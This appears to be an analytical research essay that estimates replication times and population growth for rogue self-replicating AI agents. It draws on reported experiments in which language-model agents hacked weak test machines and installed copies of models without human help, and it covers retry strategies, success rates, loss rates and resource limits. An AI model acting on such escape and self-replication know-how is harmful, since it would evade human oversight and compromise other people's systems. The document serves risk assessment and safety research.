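The four retry rules for the example chain require between 9.6 and 32 human hours per successful copy. At a speed of 4 and with a single hour of machine time, that becomes between 3.4 and 9 hours of clock time. However, the agent may have to repeat a transfer after a failure, for example because it loses the machine or can't trust the files on it. The last column assumes that the transfer takes an hour at the end of the second step, that it never fails, and that the agent repeats it whenever it repeats that step.

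| Retry rule | Human hours | Clock hours, one transfer | Clock hours, repeated transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the chain, notice failure at the end | 32 | 9 | 12 |
| Restart the chain, notice failure at once | 17.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Repeat one step, notice failure at its end | 11.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Repeat one step, notice failure at once | 9.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

An agent that notices failures only at the end of the chain makes the transfer on all four attempts. Each attempt takes 3 hours, so replication takes 12 hours. An agent that notices failures immediately reaches the transfer on only half of its attempts, so it makes two transfers on average. If it also repeats single steps, it never has to repeat the transfer, because it starts the transfer only after doing the second step correctly.

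Repeating the machine time on each attempt raises the minimum replication time. An infinitely fast agent that restarted the whole chain and succeeded on one attempt in four would still need 4 hours on average. Only a better chance of success or a way to keep the transferred files would reduce that. Under the slowest rule, doubling the agent's speed from 4 to 8 cuts the replication time from 12 hours to 8. Doubling its horizon from 4 hours to 8 instead cuts the replication time from 12 hours to 6, because the agent then needs only two attempts on average.

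### Steps that can run at the same time

So far, we have assumed that the agent does one step at a time. If it can run some steps in parallel, for example by giving them to subagents, the attempt takes as long as its critical path, which is the series of steps that takes the most time when each step has to wait for the one before it.

Suppose the agent can choose and prepare a model while it gains resources. These two steps take 2 human hours each, so running them in parallel shortens the longest path from 8 human hours to 6. Deployment still needs the results of both, and verification needs a deployed copy. An attempt then takes 2.5 hours of clock time instead of 3.

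Running steps in parallel doesn't improve the chance of success, because the agent still has to do all 8 human hours of work correctly. Using the 6-hour path in the success formula would wrongly raise the estimate from 25% to 35%. The computing power needed also stays about the same, since two subagents running for half an hour use about as much as one running for an hour.

The longest path has to be calculated in clock time, because a step with few human hours can still take the longest. If gaining resources includes a 24-hour approval, it takes 24.5 hours at a speed of 4, while preparing the model takes half an hour. Preparing the model faster wouldn't save any time overall. The agent could do almost all the preparation for deployment during the wait, so waits and work that can overlap shouldn't be added together.

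When steps may need retries, running them in parallel saves less time than their average durations suggest. Suppose the agent checks each step after finishing it and repeats it if necessary. A step that takes a human 2 hours then takes the agent 1.41 tries, or about 42 minutes, on average. If two such steps run together, the agent has to wait for the slower one, which takes 52 minutes on average. The total for the chain, including the hour of machine time, falls from 3.8 hours to 3.3. Counting the pair as 42 minutes would underestimate the total at 3.1 hours.

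### Simultaneous attempts

Several agents can also try the whole chain at the same time. If n agents each have a chance p of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Eight independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, have a 90% chance of producing at least one copy. If each attempt takes 3 hours and eight agents work in parallel, all starting again whenever they all fail, the first copy takes an average of 3.3 hours. A single agent that restarts the chain after each failure would take an average of 12 hours. Eight agents therefore get the first copy only about 3.6 times faster, and even a thousand agents would need at least the 3 hours that one attempt takes.

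These agents also use eight times the resources. The first round takes 24 agent-hours, and any overhead for starting an attempt applies eight times. If they all send weights through the same 1-gigabit connection, eight transfers of the trillion-parameter model take almost 18 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for one.

Like retries, simultaneous attempts are probably not independent. Suppose that half of all replication chains are impossible for this kind of agent and that it has a 50% chance on the rest. One attempt still has a 25% chance of success on average, but more agents help much less:

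| Simultaneous attempts | Independent | Half of chains impossible | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| 4 | 68% | 47% | 12 |
| 8 | 90% | 50% | 24 |
| 16 | 99% | 50% | 48 |

Evidence from software repair suggests that the results of agents using the same model are strongly correlated. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 with different software. The agents solved 78% and 79% of the tasks and had the same result on 93% of them. If their results had been independent, they would have agreed on about 66%. These figures imply that when one agent failed, the other succeeded only about one time in six.

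All 19 agents failed on 55 of the 500 tasks, and these tasks used 12.4% of the total computing effort. Twelve of them needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file, and human reviewers had judged them easy. The best agent found the right file every time, but usually fixed a symptom instead of the cause. Eight parallel attempts with the same misunderstanding would probably have failed too.

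Using different models could help a little more. Pairs of agents with the same software but different models agreed on 47% to 88% of tasks, though they disagreed on some of the rest because one model was better than the other. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests with up to 1,024 agents on software reproduction tasks, where pass rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. Each doubling added about the same amount to the pass rate, a much slower improvement than independent attempts would give in the example.

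### Counting each agent only once

A population model may already include simultaneous attempts. In Crawley and Tanaka's no-collaboration version, every member makes its own attempt during each interval, so the correct chance of success is the 25% for one agent. Eight copies produce an average of two new ones in 3 hours, so the population grows to ten if there are no losses.

Using the group's 90% chance for each of the eight copies would count the same agents twice. It would predict 7.2 new copies instead of two, as if every copy had seven helpers that weren't counted in the population. Dividing the replication time by the number of copies causes the same error. The 12-hour replication time applies to each copy, even though a population of eight gains its next copy after 3.3 hours on average.

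Correlation doesn't change the average of two new copies, but it makes the result less predictable. If half of all chains are impossible and all eight copies try the same one, they produce four new copies on average when the chain is possible and none when it isn't. A different equation applies when copies help each other with a single attempt, because their chance of success then depends on the size of the population.

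The 90% chance is correct if the eight agents are subagents of one controller, since they then count as one member. A new member has the same chance only if it can also run eight subagents, which takes about eight times the computing power of a single agent. If it can run only one, its chance of replicating on each attempt falls to 25%.

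## Checking the estimate against timed replications

The example chain and its 8 human hours are invented, so the method needs checking against real replications. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a US group that studies the abilities of AI agents, published an experiment that reported both success rates and clock times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the example chain gives 3 hours per attempt and a 23% to 48% chance of success. If the agent restarts after each failure, its replication time is about 6 to 13 hours. The experiment suggests roughly an hour for the same agent, although the agent there had an easier job and copied a different model.

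### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the timed run, which used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers started one agent on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It set up a copy in the US, which set up another in Finland, which set up a third in India. The sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

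The agents made three copies across four machines, since the first machine already had a running agent. Each copy took an average of 54 minutes; The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives about 50 minutes. Dividing the total time by four machines instead of three copies would wrongly give 40 minutes. This error is easy to miss because both 40 and 54 minutes fit the paper's general range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication.

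The 54 minutes cover only successful attempts. In separate tests, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. If failures last as long as successes and the agent starts again after each one, its replication time would average 162 minutes, which is coincidentally the length of the whole timed run. With a 33% chance at every stage, an agent and its copies would complete three stages in a row without a failure about 4% of the time.

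The other success rates also come from these separate tests. The 95% intervals allow only for the small number of runs:

| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65% to 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22% to 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
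| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Excluding them makes sense for a rogue agent, which we assume is already trying to replicate. But refusals were common. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, and counting these as failures would lower its success rate to 15%.

A run also counted as a success once the new model answered queries, which is a looser standard than Crawley and Tanaka's. In the timed run, the first two copies met the stricter standard because each made another copy. The third was still working when the researchers ended the experiment, so nobody knows whether it would have made one too.

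Air and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent had to get the new copy to begin replicating itself. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and a smaller Qwen model in 1 of 16, a success rate of 6% for each. If these attempts also took 54 minutes, the replication time would be about 14 hours. Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, but they show how much the result depends on what counts as a finished copy.

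### What the horizon method would have predicted

Checking the horizon method directly would require knowing how long a skilled person takes to do the same job. Without that figure, one can estimate the task's length from the success rate. With a 12-hour horizon, an 81% chance of success corresponds to a task of about 1.1 human hours on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, or 3.7 hours under a constant hazard. At four times human speed, the work would take between 17 and 56 minutes, plus machine time. This roughly matches the 30 to 60 minutes in the paper.

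The match is weak evidence for the method because the task length was chosen to fit Opus 4.6's success rate. A better test is whether the same length predicts another agent's results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 60% for a 1.1-hour task on the logistic curve with the same slope, and 32% for a 3.7-hour task under a constant hazard. GPT-5 failed all 47 runs, which would be almost impossible at either rate.

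An agent may fail a particular task every time even if its horizon implies it would sometimes succeed, as in METR's repeated runs. A replication chain is one particular task, so a measured success rate should replace the prediction from the horizon where the conditions are similar.

In this experiment, Opus 4.6 failed most often at the last step. It gained full access to the target machine in 35 of 36 runs, started the software for the new model in 34 and got a working copy in 29. Among runs that reached each step, the success rates were 97%, 97% and 85%, which multiply to the overall 81%.

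Older Claude models gained access just as reliably but usually failed afterwards. Opus 4 gained access in all 36 runs but copied the model files in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 gained access in all 37 runs and started the software in 26, but got a working copy in only 6. The improvement to 81% therefore came almost entirely from better success at setting up the copy.

Gaining resources had the shortest horizon in the example chain because of possible opposition, but it was the easiest part of this experiment because the researchers had chosen weak targets. Neither result shows how hard gaining resources would be outside a test, but the experiment suggests that deployment can be a serious obstacle even for an agent that already has a suitable machine.

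Some of the failures might be easy to fix. According to Air and colleagues, late failures usually happened because the agent filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a file transfer timed out. An agent that saved its progress could probably recover from many of these failures without restarting the whole chain.

### The 13,000 copies in the simulator

Palisade Research also built a public simulator that uses each model's measured replication time and success rate. It assumes that copies replicate too and never run out of targets. In this simulation, Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours.

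Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes about 13.7 doublings, so the doubling time is about 53 minutes. This is close to the 54 minutes that Qwen took per copy, but the first figure is for a simulated population with Opus 4.6's success rate, while the second is from three successful copies in a row by a much less reliable agent.

The simulator's figure can be checked by assuming that every copy makes one attempt per round and 81% succeed. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 each round:

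number of rounds = ln(13,000) / ln(1.81) ≈ 16

Sixteen rounds in 12 hours works out to 45 minutes per attempt, in the middle of the paper's range. Crawley and Tanaka's equation, which adds copies continuously instead of in rounds, would give about 62 minutes. Both calculations assume a single starting copy. If the simulation had started with ten, its doubling time would be about 70 minutes.

The figure of 13,000 copies is consistent with the simulator's stated rules, but it depends heavily on the success rate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's success rate is 65% to 90%, which would give about 3,000 to 29,000 copies after 16 rounds.

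A much larger problem is that Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen in the experiment, not copies of itself. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) explains that the Claude and GPT agents did this because their own model files aren't public. The new agents would therefore run on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. When the researchers used copies of this model to attack other targets, the success rate was 9% at the second stage and 6% at the third. The targets also changed, so the fall doesn't show that the copies got worse.

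The population would grow far more slowly if only the original agent had Opus 4.6's success rate. The table assumes that it continues to make copies, that every attempt takes 45 minutes, and that no copies are lost:

| Success rate of the new copies | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 81%, as in the simulator | 13,000 |
| 19%, Qwen3.5-122B's rate on the first target | About 65 |
| 6%, its rate at the third stage | About 21 |

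The simulator's result would apply better to an agent that moved its own weights, or to one whose copies could all use Opus 4.6 through someone's account. But copies running on the moved weights might need much more hardware.

### Weak targets and an unlimited supply

The researchers told the agents which machine to attack, so the agents didn't have to find targets. Each target had one fairly simple weakness, put there deliberately, and no protective software or monitoring. It also had enough graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) and disk space for the new model. On a real system, an attacker would usually need more steps to get from the weak application to control of the machine.

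Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding a suitable, vulnerable machine, since only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable GPUs. In their set-up, Qwen3.5-122B ran on two Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, so the 13,000 simulated copies would need 26,000 H100s. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single older data-centre GPU, so it would have more possible targets.

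Outside experts had similar doubts. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects worse results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't currently replicate itself because it would need too many resources.

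These objections affect different parts of an estimate. Better-protected targets would lower the chance of success, and a shortage of machines would add search time and eventually stop growth. An easily noticed transfer would mostly raise the loss rate, though it could also get an attempt stopped before the copy is working.

The paper partly answers the point about transfers. Large files and busy GPUs are normal where people work with AI, and some agents downloaded the model from its public source instead of sending it from the parent machine. The paper also cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, but that figure isn't specific to 100-gigabyte transfers, so it may greatly overstate how long a new copy would go unnoticed.

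According to The Decoder, Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit but doesn't expect today's barriers to last, because AI agents are quickly getting better at hacking. It also expects AI to help defenders. The rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later, only partly supports the claim about hacking. Both models gained access to the weak targets almost every time, so the rise shows progress in installing models but is little evidence of progress against stronger defences.

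### Other replication tests

Other tests gave the agents more help or measured separate parts of the chain. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China, in which an agent using Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts. That agent had direct access to the target from the start, so the 70% is closer to a success rate for obtaining and deploying a model than for the whole chain. Comparing it with Qwen3.6-27B's 33% would make the older model look better at replication.

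Zhang and colleagues supplied a whole cluster, and their results mainly concern whether agents choose to replicate. A population model needs that as a separate input from how long replication takes.

RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, deploying them and persisting. Where possible, it simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies. AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate.

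RepliBench scores need to be converted to single-attempt success rates before they are used in an estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but this was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to score 50%. Using 50% as the chance for a single attempt could therefore make a step look about seven times more reliable than it is.

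Hardware can also change the result. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. They suggest that such a population might take days to double. A doubling time of two days would be over 50 times the simulator's 53 minutes, perhaps mainly because models run slowly on such devices.

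The figure of days is a rough expectation for a population that doesn't exist yet, not a measured replication time. In the Anthropic tests, models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, and more capable models completed the whole chain under simplified conditions. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, the tests don't show how well a copy would work using only the device it had taken over.

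### Combining measured and inferred steps

The best use of Palisade's data is as a measurement of the steps it covers, with horizon-based estimates only for the others:

| Part of the chain | What to use |
|---|---|
| Find a suitable machine | A horizon-based estimate, because the researchers supplied the target |
| Gain access to it | The measured rate for weak targets, and a lower one for defended targets |
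| Obtain and deploy the model | The measured rate for the same agent, model and type of machine |
| Check that the copy can replicate | Tests that continue to the next copy, such as those with a 6% success rate |
| Keep the copy running | A separate estimate of the loss rate |

A step whose success rate has been measured shouldn't also go into the horizon formula. Multiplying the 81% for access and deployment by a predicted success rate for deployment would count deployment failures twice. The paper's range of 30 to 60 minutes isn't specific to Opus 4.6, so combining it with the 81% adds some uncertainty.

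Suppose Opus 4.6 first has to find a suitable machine, which would take a person 2 hours. With the 3-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used earlier for gaining resources, it has a 56% chance of success. At four times human speed, each try takes 30 minutes, so finding a machine takes about 54 minutes on average. The agent then has an 81% chance of making a working copy in 45 minutes, and has to find another machine if it fails:

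average time to a working copy = (54 + 45) / 0.81 ≈ 122 minutes

The measured steps alone would take 56 minutes, so adding the search more than doubles the total. If the agent could search only through visual interfaces, with an 18-minute horizon, the total would rise to about 3.5 hours. If stronger defences cut the 81% to 20%, the total would be about 8 hours with the original search time.

All these totals are for a copy made by Opus 4.6. The new copy would run on Qwen3.5-122B, which had a measured success rate of 19%. Even if it could find machines as well and work as fast as Opus 4.6, it would need about 8.6 hours on average to make the next working copy.

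## From replication time to population growth

In the example chain, an attempt takes 3 hours and one in four succeeds. An agent that restarts the chain after each failure therefore has a replication time of 12 hours. Without losses, a population of such agents would double in about 8.3 hours rather than 12.

### The growth equation

For agents that work independently, Crawley and Tanaka give this equation:

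growth rate = (κq − μ) / τ

Here κ is the average number of copies that a success adds, q is the chance that one attempt succeeds, μ is the share of copies lost during one attempt, and τ is the attempt time. In each interval of length τ, a population of N copies makes N attempts, gains κqN copies on average, and loses μN. If the growth rate is positive, the population grows exponentially, and its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate.

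With τ = 3 hours, q = 0.25, κ = 1 and no losses, the growth rate is 0.083 per hour and the doubling time is 8.3 hours.

Failed attempts are easy to count twice. The 12-hour replication time already includes them, so it goes with q = 1, while the 3-hour attempt time goes with q = 0.25. Either pairing gives a doubling time of 8.3 hours. Using 12 hours as τ with q = 0.25 gives 33 hours, which is four times too long. This mistake multiplies the doubling time by 1/q, so it matters most for unreliable agents. For an agent that succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests, it adds only 23% to the doubling time.

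The doubling time also depends on κ. If a success gave access to a machine with room for four copies, and the agent started all four in the same 3 hours, the population would double in 2.1 hours. If each success produced one copy and only half of those copies could replicate, κ would be 0.5 and the doubling time would be 16.6 hours, counting only the copies that can replicate.

### Losses and the break-even point

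The share lost per attempt, μ, depends on how long an attempt takes. If defenders and faults remove copies at a fixed hourly rate m, then μ is about mτ, provided that this is small. Writing T for the replication time (τ/q), the equation becomes:

growth rate = κ/T − m

The population therefore grows only if T is below κ/m. Since 1/m is the average life of a copy, the replication time has to be shorter than the average life multiplied by the number of copies per success. With κ = 1, the doubling times are:

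| Average life of a copy | Replication time 12 hours | Replication time 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 8.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 7 days | 9.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 24 hours | 16.6 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 15 hours | 42 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 12 hours | No growth | 8.3 hours |
| 8 hours | Shrinks | 16.6 hours |

Without losses, halving the replication time halves the doubling time. When copies live for 15 hours on average, the same change cuts the doubling time by a factor of six. When copies are lost about as fast as they are made, a small error in the replication time or the loss rate can change whether the model predicts growth or decline.

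Removals after failed attempts add to the hourly losses. In the earlier example, where defenders remove a copy after one failure in five, these removals add 0.15 to μ. If copies would otherwise last 24 hours on average, the hourly losses add another 0.125. The total of 0.275 exceeds the 0.25 copies added per attempt, so the population would slowly shrink. Without the removals after failures, it would double every 16.6 hours.

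The approximation μ ≈ mτ also becomes inaccurate when attempts are long. If the average life is 24 hours, it gives a loss of 12.5% during a 3-hour attempt, close to the exact 11.8%. For a 24-hour attempt it gives 100%, but the exact figure is 63%.

Even a population with a positive growth rate can die out by chance while it is small. Suppose each copy replicates and disappears at constant rates, with a replication time of 12 hours and an average life of 24 hours. A population that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, compared with about 0.1% for one that starts from ten. The equation describes the average over many such populations, so it is a poor guide to what happens to a single escaped copy.

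### Why the spread of replication times matters

Two agents with the same average replication time can produce populations that grow at different speeds. The Euler–Lotka equation, which demographers use to calculate population growth from birth and survival rates, shows why:

1 = ∫ e^(−ra) × l(a) × b(a) da, over all ages a from zero upwards

Here r is the growth rate, l(a) is the share of copies still running at age a, and b(a) is the rate at which a copy of that age makes new ones. In a population growing at rate r, the group of copies that started a hours ago was initially e^(−ra) times the size of today's group of new copies. If we multiply each older group's initial size by its survival share and its copying rate, then add up the results over all ages, we get today's number of new copies, since each one has a parent of some age. Dividing both sides by that number gives the 1 in the equation.

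If copies succeed at a constant rate κ/T and disappear at a constant rate m, the integral equals κ/(T(r + m)). Setting this to 1 gives Crawley and Tanaka's equation again, r = κ/T − m. Their equation therefore describes a copy that is equally likely to succeed at every moment, including its first minute. Replication times then follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few very long ones.

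Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people each patient infects from how fast an epidemic grows. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, compare two formulas in common use:

R = 1 + rT, and R = e^(rT)

R is the number of infections that a typical case causes, and T is the average generation interval, or the time from one person's infection to that of someone they infect. The linear and exponential formulas for calculating R from T and the growth rate can give very different results. For hepatitis C, with an interval of about 20 years, the same growth rate gives an R of 2.9 with the linear formula and 6.8 with the exponential one. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that the formulas differ only in the distribution of intervals they assume. The linear formula is correct if the intervals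 are exponentially distributed, and the exponential formula is correct if they are all the same.

To apply this to agents, one can treat a successful replication as one copy becoming two, since the parent starts again alongside its new copy. Setting R to 2 gives a doubling time of T if every replication takes exactly T, and 0.69T if replication times are exponentially distributed with mean T. In the example, the doubling time is 12 hours in the first case and 8.3 hours in the second.

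*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose spread can be adjusted. With R = 2 and an average replication time of 12 hours, it gives:

| Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0% (all the same) | 12 hours |
| 25% | 11.7 hours |
| 50% | 11.0 hours |
| 100% (exponential) | 8.3 hours |
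| 200% | 2.2 hours |

Variation in replication time speeds up growth because the early copies more than make up for the late ones. If half of all replications took 6 hours and half took 18, the average would still be 12 hours, but the population would double in 10.9 hours.

The example chain's true doubling time is a little above 8.3 hours, because no copy can succeed before its first 3-hour attempt ends. If copies succeed only at the end of an attempt, the population grows by 25% every 3 hours and doubles in 9.3 hours. The gap is proportionally wider for reliable agents, whose replication times vary less. With an 81% chance of success and 45-minute attempts, Crawley and Tanaka's equation gives a doubling time of 39 minutes, compared with 53 minutes if copies appear only when an attempt ends.

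The spread in replication times also affects the break-even point. If every replication took exactly 12 hours, the population would grow only if copies lasted more than 17.3 hours on average, rather than more than 12. This is because a copy that disappeared after 11 hours would never have replicated, whereas with exponentially distributed times it probably would have.

A population can grow even if some of its members never replicate. Suppose half of all new copies start in situations where they cannot replicate, and the rest succeed on half of their 3-hour attempts. The population still doubles every 9.3 hours, the same rate as if every copy had a 25% chance of success on each attempt. This assumes that each new copy's situation is independent of its parent's. If copies inherited their parent's situation instead, some populations would grow quickly and others not at all.

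The spread is hard to measure accurately. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intervals that models need from those that investigators observe by following cases forward or tracing them backward. In a growing population, tracing backward finds too many short intervals because most potential parents started recently. In the example with exponentially distributed times, an investigator who traced each new copy back to when its parent began trying would find an average of 6 hours, half the true replication time. Using 6 hours in the growth equation would make the population appear to double in 4.2 hours.

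### When copies work together

In the equation for independent agents, a population twice as large gains and loses twice as many copies, so its size doesn't affect whether it grows. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is about agents that share one attempt and pool what they find.

They model an attempt as a search through branching sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of sequences to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They also assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. If the useful work is proportional to the number of agents, the chance that a joint attempt succeeds is:

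p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much the group gains from extra members. A joint success is assumed to let the whole population add κ copies per member, for example because the agents have found a way past a shared barrier. The growth rate is then (κp(N) − μ)/τ, and the population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for N gives the threshold:

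threshold = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the group still reaches the break-even rate at about 463 agents. Populations smaller than this shrink and larger ones grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

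The parameters are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka's example | 463 |
| Break-even success rate of 25% instead of 20% | 2,900 |
| Tested group succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| β of 0.025 | 1,780 |
| β of 0.069 | 88 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents | 1,714 |
| A shared bottleneck limits useful work | 550 |
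| Crowding reduces useful work in large groups | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 |

The last three rows are Crawley and Tanaka's variants, and the others follow from the formula. They fitted the formula to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, and obtained values from 0.025 to 0.069. Results for the same model on the same benchmark can therefore imply a threshold of 88 or 1,780, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. Each fit has only three points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add new members to a population.

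Luck matters more in this model than in the one for independent agents, where good and bad results average out in a large population. Here all agents share one attempt, so they succeed or fail together. Suppose a success adds one copy per member and 20% of the population disappears during each attempt. At the threshold, the population has a 20% chance of growing by 80% and an 80% chance of shrinking by 20%. Its expected size stays the same, but a typical population shrinks over repeated attempts because the rare successes don't make up for the frequent losses. With these values, typical populations would start to grow only above about 7,800 agents. The difference is much smaller if each attempt adds and removes only a few percent of the population.

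A task horizon can't be used to estimate β because it comes from tests of single agents. Estimating β requires running the same task with groups of different sizes. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They recommend "population pacing", gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled conditions while measuring how success changes with group size. They don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

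### Where exponential growth stops

At a doubling time of 8.3 hours, one copy would become 100,000 in less than six days if resources were unlimited. Ten times the resources would allow only another 28 hours of growth. Replication time therefore determines how quickly a population reaches its resource limit, but has little bearing on how high that limit is.

Suitable targets may run out first. Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources are plentiful, and they suggest making κ depend on population size where resources are scarce. Scarcity could also lengthen the search for machines. In the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, finding a machine took 54 minutes on average, and a working copy took about 2 hours in total. If the search time were inversely proportional to the number of targets left, a copy would take 3.1 hours with half of the targets left and 12 hours with a tenth left.

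A simple model multiplies the rate of new copies by the share of machines still free. If there are K suitable machines, one for each copy, then:

growth rate = (κ/T) × (1 − N/K) − m

The population settles where this rate is zero, at K × (1 − mT/κ). With κ = 1, an average life of 24 hours and a replication time of 12 hours, copies would occupy half of the machines. Halving the replication time would raise this to three quarters, which is only 1.5 times as many copies, although the population would get there much sooner. Detection could impose a similar limit even if machines were plentiful, if a larger population attracted more attention. A population with a 12-hour replication time would stop growing once the average life of its copies fell to 12 hours.

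Hardware sets a stricter limit for large models. Palisade's set-up for Qwen3.5-122B used two H100 GPUs per copy, so 100,000 copies would need 200,000 H100s.

Money works differently because a population can earn more of it. METR (2024) concluded that there were no decisive barriers to rogue agents reaching thousands or millions of human equivalents, although it had initially thought they might struggle to earn enough to expand. For example, capturing 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which fraudsters use email to trick companies into sending them money, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the $10 an hour assumed in the earlier savings example, each copy costs $87,600 a year, so $300 million a year would support about 3,400 copies. Millions of copies would need much cheaper computing or far more income.

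Access to the financial system may be another obstacle. AISI found that the models it tested on RepliBench were good at using computing suppliers' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments, but failed completely at simulated versions of the identity checks that banks and other financial companies require. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. A human accomplice could also pass the checks for them.

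Growth is also limited by how fast the copies earn money. If all copies save separately, as in the savings example, the population doubles every 35 days. If they pool their money and start a new copy whenever they have enough, new copies begin saving earlier and the population doubles in about 24 days. Either way, the copies' earnings would fall if too many competed for the same work, and growth would stop once they earned no more than they cost to run.

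### A scenario in which doubling takes weeks

A published scenario implies much slower growth than the laboratory timings. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) adds a wave of self-replicating agents, starting in mid-2026, to *AI 2027*, an earlier story about AI development. The number of agents reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million in mid-2027.

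The summary gives no starting number, so the doubling time of the first wave depends on the number assumed. Growth from a single copy at the start of July to 100,000 at the start of November would mean a doubling every 7.4 days. Growth from 1,000 copies would mean one every 18.5 days. The tenfold increase from 100,000 to 1 million takes 3.3 doublings. It occurs between November and "early 2027", which implies a doubling time of roughly 27 to 46 days if "early 2027" means February to April. Growth from 1 million to 1.7 million is slower still, with a doubling time of roughly 80 to 200 days.

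Even 7.4 days is about 20 times the example chain's 8.3 hours and 200 times the 53 minutes implied by Palisade's simulator. It is closer to the doubling time that Zhou and Freeman suggest for small models on cheap devices, which is measured in days.

Fast replication combined with heavy losses could produce such slow growth, but only if the two almost exactly balanced. With a replication time of 12 hours and a doubling time of 27 days, copies would have to disappear at 98.7% of the rate at which new ones appeared. If losses were 2% higher, the population would shrink. Defenders are unlikely to maintain that balance for months by accident. A shortage of resources can maintain it automatically, because each copy that disappears leaves a machine or some income for another.

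In the scenario, several things besides replication affect the number of agents. Most agents try to earn money, and many receive starting funds from people. Governments shut some of them down and tighten identity checks for buying computing power. When a stronger model leaks in early 2027, it replaces most existing agents, so part of the rise to a million may come from people deploying it, not from agents copying themselves. The figures are one author's forecast, not measurements of a real population's growth.

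Ånestrand describes the November population as still below "saturation", the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. Resources could still set the pace below that point, because a population with plenty of machines left to rent will grow slowly if each copy needs weeks to earn the rent. In a discussion of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter also argues for a fixed ceiling of a few million copies at most, because the leaked model is so large.

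Laboratory timings are most useful for estimating the early growth of a population that gets its machines and models free, for example by breaking into systems. For agents that have to pay for them, the time it takes to get money could matter far more.

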